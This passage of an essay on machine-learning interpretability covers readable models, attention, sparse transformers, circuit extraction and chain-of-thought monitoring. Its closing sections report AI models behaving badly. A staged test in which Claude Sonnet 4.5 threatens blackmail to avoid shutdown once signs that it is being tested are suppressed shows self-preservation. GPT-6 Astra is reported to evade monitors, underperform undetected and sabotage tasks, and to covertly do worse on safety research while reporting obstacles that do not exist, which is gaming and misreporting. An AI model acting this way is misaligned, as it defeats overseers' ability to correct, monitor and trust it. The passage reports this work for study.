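*Investigating the Duality of Interpretability and Explainability in Machine Learning* (2025) describes a comparison by Johansson and colleagues on 16 classification problems from drug research, in which the opaque ensembles were only somewhat more accurate than the trees and rule lists. It also describes a study of real policy problems that found no direct trade-off between accuracy and explainability. That study only partly supports Rudin, because it also found that readable models were not inherently easier to explain.

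Averages can hide large differences between problems. *XNNTab* (2025) compares models on seven tables of data by their macro F1, a score from 0 to 1 that gives rare and common classes equal weight. On five tables, the better of a decision tree and a logistic regression came within 0.05 of the best black box. On the other two, the better readable model scored 0.844 against the best black box's 0.942, and 0.448 against 0.638. A bank could accept a gap of 0.05 to get readable rules, but a gap of 0.19 would be hard to defend.

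The paper's own model narrows these gaps. It re-expresses a network's hidden layer as features, only a few of which are active at a time, and it scored 0.634 on the hardest problem. The paper counts this model as fully interpretable, the sort of claim that Jacovi and Goldberg would want to test.

Black boxes for tables have also improved. Tabular foundation models are large networks trained in advance on many tables, which make predictions for a new table from its known cases. *Interpretable Tabular Foundation Models via In-Context Kernel Regression* (2026) replaces the last step of one such network with a weighted average of known outcomes. The prediction for Anna would be an average of past borrowers' results, with the borrowers most similar to her counting most. Across 55 datasets, one version was right 82.87 per cent of the time, compared with 83.05 per cent for the original network and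 83.33 per cent for an ensemble of such networks. A clerk could look up the borrowers who counted most, but the network's opaque layers would still determine which borrowers were treated as similar to Anna.

*Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (2026) compares 16 readable methods on 216 tables of real data. For predicting quantities, explainable boosting machines and symbolic regression, which searches for a short formula, did best. Models designed to be especially small took much longer to train. The comparison helps someone choose among readable models, but because it includes only those, it can't show how much accuracy people give up by choosing a readable model.

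These results support a narrower version of the third step. A readable model loses little or no accuracy on many tables of data, but researchers have to try one to know whether this holds for a particular table. Rudin's claim is harder to accept for images, because the networks that achieved equal accuracy are only partly readable.

Rudin replies that benchmarks miss the main benefit of readable models, because researchers cannot correct the data in a benchmark. When she worked on predicting failures in New York's electrical grid, different algorithms performed within 1 per cent of one another. The large gains came from reading the models, finding errors in the records and starting again. This is a good reason to begin with a readable model, although LIME's users also found faults in training data from explanations of a black-box model.

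### Why firms keep their black boxes

Madsen and colleagues think people arguing over accuracy overlook how companies work. Many firms take a ready-made model and think about explaining it later, and few employ people who could design a readable one for their problem. Insurers and lenders therefore use post-hoc explanations even for important decisions. Rudin accepts that readable models take more time and expertise, but argues that the extra effort is worth it to avoid a flawed decision about bail or treatment.

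She thinks the incentives of companies that sell predictions are a bigger obstacle. A firm can charge courts for a secret formula with 130 inputs, but it could hardly charge them for each use of three published rules. The firm also isn't the one harmed when the formula is wrong; the prisoner is.

She therefore proposed two laws. The stronger would forbid a black box in certain high-stakes decisions if an equally accurate readable model exists. The weaker would require any organisation that introduces a black box to report how accurate readable models are on the same task. The weaker law would be easier to enforce, because a regulator would not have to prove that a suitable model exists. Under it, Anna's bank would have to try a rule list and publish the result, so Anna could see how much accuracy the bank had gained by using a network that neither she nor its clerks can read.

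## How do the three approaches carry over to language models?

A language model predicts the next token, which is a word or part of a word, from the text before it. Suppose Anna's bank replaces its form with a letter from the applicant and uses a language model to read it. The input is now several hundred tokens instead of five facts with obvious meanings, and the model has many billions of adjustable numbers instead of 141. Nearly all current language models are transformers, which keep a long list of numbers for each token and update it in a series of layers. Researchers have tried all three approaches on networks that process text, but nobody has yet produced a readable account of a whole large model.

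### Do attention weights explain a prediction?

Attention was an early candidate for a readable part of a language model. In the mid-2010s, a typical network for text read one word at a time and produced a list of numbers at each position. The attention step gave each position a weight, with the weights adding up to 1, and passed on the weighted sum of the lists. Because the prediction depended on these weights, many researchers displayed them to show which words had influenced it.

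In *Attention is not Explanation* (2019), Jain and Wallace disputed the claim that attention weights explain a model's predictions. They found that the weights often agreed poorly with the slope of the output with respect to each word, and with the effect of deleting the word. For many predictions, they also found very different weights that left the output almost unchanged.

Suppose Anna's letter mentions a "missed payment". When the network processes "payment", it carries forward information from "missed", so both positions hold the same evidence for refusal, say 0.9, and all the others hold none. The weighted sum is 0.81 whether the weights are 0.8 on "missed" and 0.1 on "payment" or the other way around, so a clerk would read two different explanations from the same result.

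Wiegreffe and Pinter replied the same year in *Attention is not not Explanation*. Jain and Wallace had changed the weights for one prediction at a time and left the rest of the network alone, but training sets all the parts together. We can't learn much about a trained network from weights that training would never produce. Wiegreffe and Pinter also trained complete networks to make the same predictions with different attention weights. These weights were less useful than the originals when built into a simpler model.

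They argue convincingly that a second possible explanation doesn't make the first one false, but this doesn't solve the problem in Anna's letter. Madsen and colleagues point out that a black box produces the numbers at each position and can move information between words in the process. An attention weight therefore shows how much the network drew on a position, but not which words supplied the information there.

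### Networks with most of their connections removed

A more thorough approach is to make every part of the network easier to trace. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) trained transformers on Python code with most of the weights forced to zero. After each training step, they kept the largest weights in each table of weights and set the rest to zero. They kept all the weights at first, then gradually fewer. In the sparsest models, only about one weight in 1,000 remained, so each unit had few connections for a researcher to follow.

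The OpenAI researchers estimate that a sparse model needs 100 to 1,000 times as much computation to train and run as an ordinary ("dense") model of similar ability. If the total size stays the same, removing more weights makes the model easier to trace but worse at predicting code. A larger model with the same number of surviving weights is both easier to trace and better at predicting code, but the researchers had trouble keeping models readable beyond tens of millions of surviving weights. They don't expect sparse models ever to match the best dense ones. These results therefore don't support Rudin's claim that readable models are often just as accurate.

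The surviving weights are also not all easy to understand. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026), in *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, tested them one at a time. Their program sets a weight to zero, finds the places in a text where the predictions change most, and has a language model write a short rule for recognising such places. For example, one weight affected predictions mostly around words such as "called" and "shouted".

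The program then tests the rule on new text. Suppose removing a weight raises the model's error by 0.010. If putting the weight back only where the rule applies removes 0.009 of that increase, the rule recovers 90 per cent of the effect. Putting it back only where the rule doesn't apply should recover very little, say 15 per cent. The score is the lower of 90 and 100 − 15, which is 85, and a rule needs 75 to pass. The rule must also apply to no more than half of the text, since a rule that applied everywhere would recover the whole effect without describing anything.

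| Model | Nonzero weights with a reliable description |
|---|---|
| Sparse, trained on code by Gao and colleagues | 15.0% |
| Sparse, trained on simple stories | 9.6% |
| Dense, trained on the same stories | 1.5% |
| Dense, trained on general text | 0.4% |

Sparse training helps, but about 85 per cent of the surviving weights in the best model still could not be described successfully. Even a successful description covers only when a weight matters, not what it contributes. Some of the failures may involve weights that make sense only in groups, like those in Towell and Shavlik's M-of-N rules.

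### Recovering an automaton

Extraction from a network that reads sequences often produces an automaton, a diagram of states with arrows showing how each new symbol moves the system from one state to another. Suppose the bank has a recurrent network that reads a borrower's monthly record, written as P for paid and L for late, and outputs whether to flag the borrower. The extraction program runs the network on short records, then on the same records with another month added.

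| Record so far | Flagged now? | Flagged after another L? |
|---|---|---|
| nothing, P, or LP | no | no |
| L or PL | no | yes |
| LL or LLP | yes | yes |

The network flags neither P nor L, but after one more late payment it flags L and not P, so they need different states. P and LP behave alike in every test so far, so they can share a state. The three rows become three states, and the arrows between them show that the network flags anyone who has ever been late twice in a row.

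The computer scientist Dana Angluin published this procedure, called L*, in 1987. Its second half searches for records on which the automaton and the network disagree. Suppose the network clears the flag after ten payments on time. The automaton above would be wrong about LL followed by ten Ps, and the program would have to add states. If P and L are equally common, fewer than one random record in 1,000 ends with ten Ps, so random testing could easily miss the error. Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav (2018) instead compared the automaton with a simplified map of the network's internal states, refining the map whenever the two disagreed. They found mistakes this way in networks that had scored perfectly on their test data.

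Automata suit small problems with few symbols. A language model's vocabulary has tens of thousands of tokens, and even to keep track of nested brackets, an automaton needs another state for every level of depth. Language model researchers therefore usually try to extract the part of the network that does one narrow task.

### Recovering a circuit

Such a part is called a circuit. Gao and colleagues looked for circuits for 20 simple tasks, each with two possible answers. In one task, the model must close quoted text with the same kind of quotation mark, single or double, that opened it.

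Their program gives a switch to each node, which is either a unit or a place where one part of the network reads or writes a number. It leaves the weights unchanged and learns which switches to turn off, so that the network uses as few nodes as possible while keeping the error on the task low. A node that is off stays fixed at its average value over ordinary text. Mørch and colleagues removed points from brain scans in much the same way in 1995, but those points were inputs to the network, not parts of it.

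The quotation-mark circuit has 12 nodes and nine connections, and it works in two steps:

1. In an early layer, one unit responds to any opening quotation mark. Another is positive for a double mark and negative for a single one.
2. In a later layer, an attention step uses the first unit to find the opening mark and copies the value of the second, which determines the closing mark.

To check each circuit, the researchers switched off every node outside it, and the model still did the task. When they switched off only the circuit's nodes, the model did the task badly. At the same task error, circuits from sparse models had about one sixteenth as many connections as circuits from dense models that predicted code equally well.

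A harder test of a circuit is to use it to predict mistakes that nobody has seen yet. To close a list, the model needs one bracket if the list is flat and two if it is nested. The circuit averages the number of opening brackets over the text so far and compares the result with a threshold. Suppose the threshold is 0.15. A nested list with two opening brackets in ten tokens averages 0.2, which is above the threshold. If the list grows to 40 tokens, the average falls to 0.05, and the model should wrongly treat the list as flat. Gao and colleagues found that long lists caused this mistake even in the complete model and in dense models of similar ability. This is better evidence than a fidelity score on familiar examples, because the researchers predicted the mistake from the circuit.

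They are cautious about the rest because they studied three circuits closely, chose them because they looked simple, and spent about a day on each, part of it removing nodes that the program had left in by mistake. Fixing nodes at their averages is also an imperfect test of faithfulness. Circuits for harder behaviour in larger models would be enormous, the same problem that made long rule sets useless in the 1990s.

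Most people use dense models, so the researchers also tried training a sparse model alongside an existing dense one, with translators between them at every layer. The sparse model is a surrogate, like Craven and Shavlik's tree, but it must match the dense model's internal steps as well as its answers. When the researchers changed the sparse model's record of which quotation mark had opened the text and translated that change back to the dense model, the dense model became much more likely to use the other mark. The effect was weaker on a second task. Two tasks are too few to show that the method works in general, but if it did, it would answer the old objection that a surrogate can match a model's answers while reaching them in a different way.

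### Reading the silent steps of a working model

Researchers in mechanistic interpretability study a trained network's internal parts to work out what it computes. When the network stays in use, this is post-hoc explanation, but unlike LIME or Kernel SHAP, it relies on the model's internals. The work is difficult partly because a single unit often responds to several unrelated things. A common hypothesis, called superposition, is that networks represent more concepts than they have units by spreading each concept over many units, much like the distributed representations that Thrun saw as a problem in 1994.

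Many researchers therefore look for patterns across units. Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, looked for patterns that make a model more likely to say a particular word, either immediately or later. Their method, the Jacobian lens, starts with slopes. For each layer, they calculate how a small change in a token's numbers would change the numbers in the final layer, at that position and all later ones, and average this over 1,000 texts:

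*J* = average of ∂*h*(final) / ∂*h*(layer)

Here *h* is the list of numbers. To read a layer, the method multiplies its numbers by *J*, then applies the table the model normally uses to turn its final numbers into a score for every token. The highest-scoring tokens are the reading.

Averaged slopes can cancel out, as with Rasmussen and colleagues' brain scans. In a language model, this happens if a pattern makes a word more likely in some texts and less likely in others. Gurnee and colleagues accept this because they want patterns that the model can generally put into words, not a pattern's effect in one particular text.

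One of their test sentences begins "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", and the model answers "8". The word "spider" appears in neither the question nor the answer, but it appears in the readings from the middle layers. When the researchers swapped the amounts of the "spider" and "ant" patterns and changed nothing else, the answer became "6". On 50 questions with one unspoken step, such swaps produced the intended answer 70 per cent of the time in Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 54 per cent in the smaller Haiku 4.5.

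Swapping the animals took effect at earlier layers than swapping the answers directly, which suggests that the model first found the animal and then used it to find the number. If the animal swap had worked only because the "spider" pattern contained some of the pattern for "8", both swaps should have worked at the same layers.

A reading alone doesn't prove that the model uses the word. The researchers gave a model passages in Spanish, and the word "Spanish" appeared in the readings whatever the task was. Replacing the pattern for "Spanish" with the one for "French" changed the answer when the model had to name the language or a famous author who wrote in it. When the model only had to continue the passage, it still wrote fluent Spanish after the swap. An auditor who inferred from the readings that the "Spanish" pattern had guided both the answers and the continuation would be wrong about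 the continuation.

The lens also misses most of what happens inside the model. It finds only concepts that fit into a single token, its readings are mostly noise in the first third of the layers, and the patterns it finds account for at most a tenth of the variation in the model's activations.

Reading a model's internal activity can change what people conclude about the model. Anthropic's summary *A global workspace in language models* (2026) describes a staged test in which the company's own model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, could blackmail an executive who planned to shut it down. The model never did, but "fake" and "fictional" appeared in readings of its internal activity. When the researchers suppressed these and related patterns, it sometimes threatened blackmail. Its good behaviour may therefore have depended partly on signs that the situation was a test, and nobody could have learned this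 from its answers.

### How new is mechanistic interpretability?

Mueller and colleagues suggest that the first mechanistic study was "arguably" the 1986 paper by Rumelhart and colleagues that popularised backpropagation, the standard way of calculating how to adjust a network's weights. Rumelhart and colleagues inspected every weight and activation in a small network and compared the method it had learned with how a person would expect to solve the task. Mueller and colleagues say the rule extraction of the 1990s continued this idea, though they don't call that work mechanistic.

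They also say that researchers of the time had not yet taken up interventions, or changing part of a network to see what happens. At least one program, Towell and Shavlik's, was a partial exception because it tested groups of weights by setting their contribution to zero. Researchers now call this ablation, and Gao and colleagues' circuit tests use the same basic idea.

Whether the older work counts as "mechanistic" depends on the definition. Saphra and Wiegreffe, in *Mechanistic?* (2024), distinguish four uses of the word. The narrow technical use requires a claim about causes, and the broad one covers any study of a model's internals. The two cultural uses refer to one community of researchers or, loosely, to all interpretability research. Reading rules from weights clearly fits the broad technical use. Saphra and Wiegreffe trace the confusion to a split between researchers who had long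 studied language-processing networks and a newer community that developed separately.

Their account is a history, not a citation count, but recent papers offer some examples. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim trace the study of circuits in weights back to articles from 2020. When Gao and colleagues discuss related work, they cite the 1990 pruning paper from which Mørch and colleagues took the idea of saliency, but nothing on rule extraction. Two papers can't establish a general habit, though they fit the citation gaps found in XAI research. The omission may have done little harm in this case, since 1990s programs would not run on a transformer. The older work on how to judge an explanation would have been easier to reuse.

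### Where does a model's written reasoning belong?

Many language models now write out their reasoning, or "chain of thought", before they answer. This doesn't fit neatly into any of the three approaches. If a model gives its answer first and then writes an explanation, the explanation is post-hoc and can't have influenced the answer. Reasoning written beforehand can influence it, because each token becomes input for the ones that follow. The text is therefore part of the calculation, as the bank's three rules were, but a black box produces each step and determines how it is used.

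The model may also do important steps without writing them down. When Gurnee and colleagues asked Claude Opus 4.5 to calculate (4 + 17) × 2 + 7, it immediately gave the correct answer. The intermediate results, 21 and 42, appeared in the readings in that order. If the model had written them down, a reader couldn't have been sure that it needed to write them to reach the answer.

Altering a model's written reasoning can show whether its answer depends on that reasoning. Lanham and colleagues did this in 2023, for instance by cutting the reasoning short or inserting mistakes, and found that the effect on the answer varied greatly between tasks. Turpin and colleagues instead altered the question, by first showing models example questions in which the first option was always correct. The models then favoured the first option on new questions, but their reasoning gave other justifications and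 almost never mentioned the pattern.

Those models are now old, and recent research has concentrated on the more practical question of whether someone who reads the reasoning can catch bad behaviour, a property called monitorability. Monitoring would be less reliable if a model could change its written reasoning at will and still do the task. The Decoder's *AI models can barely control their own reasoning* describes a set of more than 14,000 test tasks that measure this ability. A model might have to answer a genetics question without using the word "chromosome" in its reasoning. GPT-5.2, which had to avoid "XOR", wrote in its reasoning that it had already used the word and then used it four more times. Most of the models tested succeeded less than 10 per cent of the time, which OpenAI found encouraging.

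The results for GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026, were much less encouraging. Financial Express' *AI can explain how it ‘thinks’* reports how often three OpenAI models changed their reasoning as instructed, for reasoning of 750 to 1,250 tokens:

| Model | Followed the instruction |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 Thinking | 1.7% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 16.1% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 60.9% |

OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) states that Astra was less monitorable than GPT-5.6 Sol and less likely to include incriminating information in its reasoning. When testers pushed Astra to evade the monitors, it could deliberately do badly on a test without being detected, and it got past the monitors on some sabotage tasks. Some of its successful simulated attacks contained no written reasoning. OpenAI found no sign of hidden messages inside innocent-looking text, and notes that most of these results come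 from tests in which OpenAI told the model to evade monitoring. Overall, Astra broke safety restrictions less often than its predecessor.

A model's ability to change its written reasoning doesn't prove that it normally misreports how it reasons. A later finding is stronger evidence of misreporting, because nobody had told the model to hide anything. Zvi Mowshowitz's *GPT-6 Astra Covertly Underperforms on Safety Research Tasks* quotes OpenAI researchers who noticed Astra abandoning working solutions and reporting obstacles that didn't exist. In a follow-up test, Astra met about 10 per cent of the hidden marking criteria when the researchers presented coding tasks as safety research, and about 16 per cent when they presented matching tasks as capabilities research. In most of the original sessions, the written reasoning contained no obvious decision to do worse. The model may have made the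 decision without writing it down, or there may have been no single decision to write. In either case, the written reasoning explained the behaviour poorly.

The trend seems to be continuing. OpenAI's report on the next version, quoted in Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, says that version evades this kind of monitoring better than GPT-6 Astra in some tests. Design changes could also move reasoning out of the text. According to Fortune (2026), Astra uses looped transformers, which pass their internal numbers through the same layers repeatedly. Several safety researchers worried less about Astra than about other companies taking the technique further, until nobody could read any of a model's reasoning. Monitors would then have to rely on a model's actions and methods that read its internal numbers.

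### Three proposals beyond design and post-hoc explanation

Madsen and colleagues argued in 2024 that neither designing readable models nor explaining finished ones had worked well enough. Networks designed to be readable usually have only one readable part, such as attention. Researchers repeatedly propose a post-hoc method, many others adopt it, and someone then shows that it isn't faithful to the model. Probing, for example, trains a small classifier to find properties such as parts of speech in a network's internal numbers. Probes did equally well on untrained networks or randomised data, so their success was weak evidence of what a network had learned.

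The paper describes three alternatives. All three keep a general-purpose network but train it with explanation in mind.

The first is to train the model so that a chosen explanation method becomes faithful. For example, an explainer could select a few words from Anna's letter, and a predictor could decide from those words alone. If the two are trained together, the explainer might work out the decision and signal it by selecting "the" for refusal and "and" for a loan. The predictor would be accurate and would have relied on the selected word, but Anna would learn nothing about the reasons for the decision. Training them separately prevents this, although the explanations may still fail on unusual letters.

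The second is to build a model whose explanations are easy to test. If certain words matter, deleting them should change the prediction, but an ordinary model may make odd predictions when words are missing. Training the model on texts with random words removed fixes this. A program can then try many selections of words and keep the one whose removal changes the prediction most. Researchers have done this with standard language models without changing their design.

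The third is to have the model explain itself. Madsen and colleagues considered this dangerous without solid evidence that the explanations are faithful, and they knew of no way to ensure faithfulness. Models learn to explain themselves from examples written or approved by people who don't know how the models work. Training therefore rewards convincing explanations, whether or not they are true.

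The paper's point that most firms use ready-made models also counts against its first two proposals. Retraining an existing model is easier than designing a new one, but a bank that pays per query to use a language model can't do either. Deleting words shows only which words mattered, not how the model used them, which was Rudin's complaint about saliency maps. The paper acknowledges that it leaves aside whether people can understand the explanations, and that basic statistical models such as linear regression will remain in use.

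Their criticism of post-hoc methods also applies less well to newer work. When researchers swap "spider" for "ant", they change the model and check the result, which a probe doesn't do, although 30 per cent of such swaps failed even in the larger models. The same research gives the third proposal a little support. The patterns that Claude models could report also carried much of their unspoken reasoning, so an accurate self-report is at least possible for some questions. Accurate self-reports would be harder for the many tasks that bypass those patterns. For example, a model that can name the language of a Spanish passage may still be unable to report how it keeps writing in Spanish.
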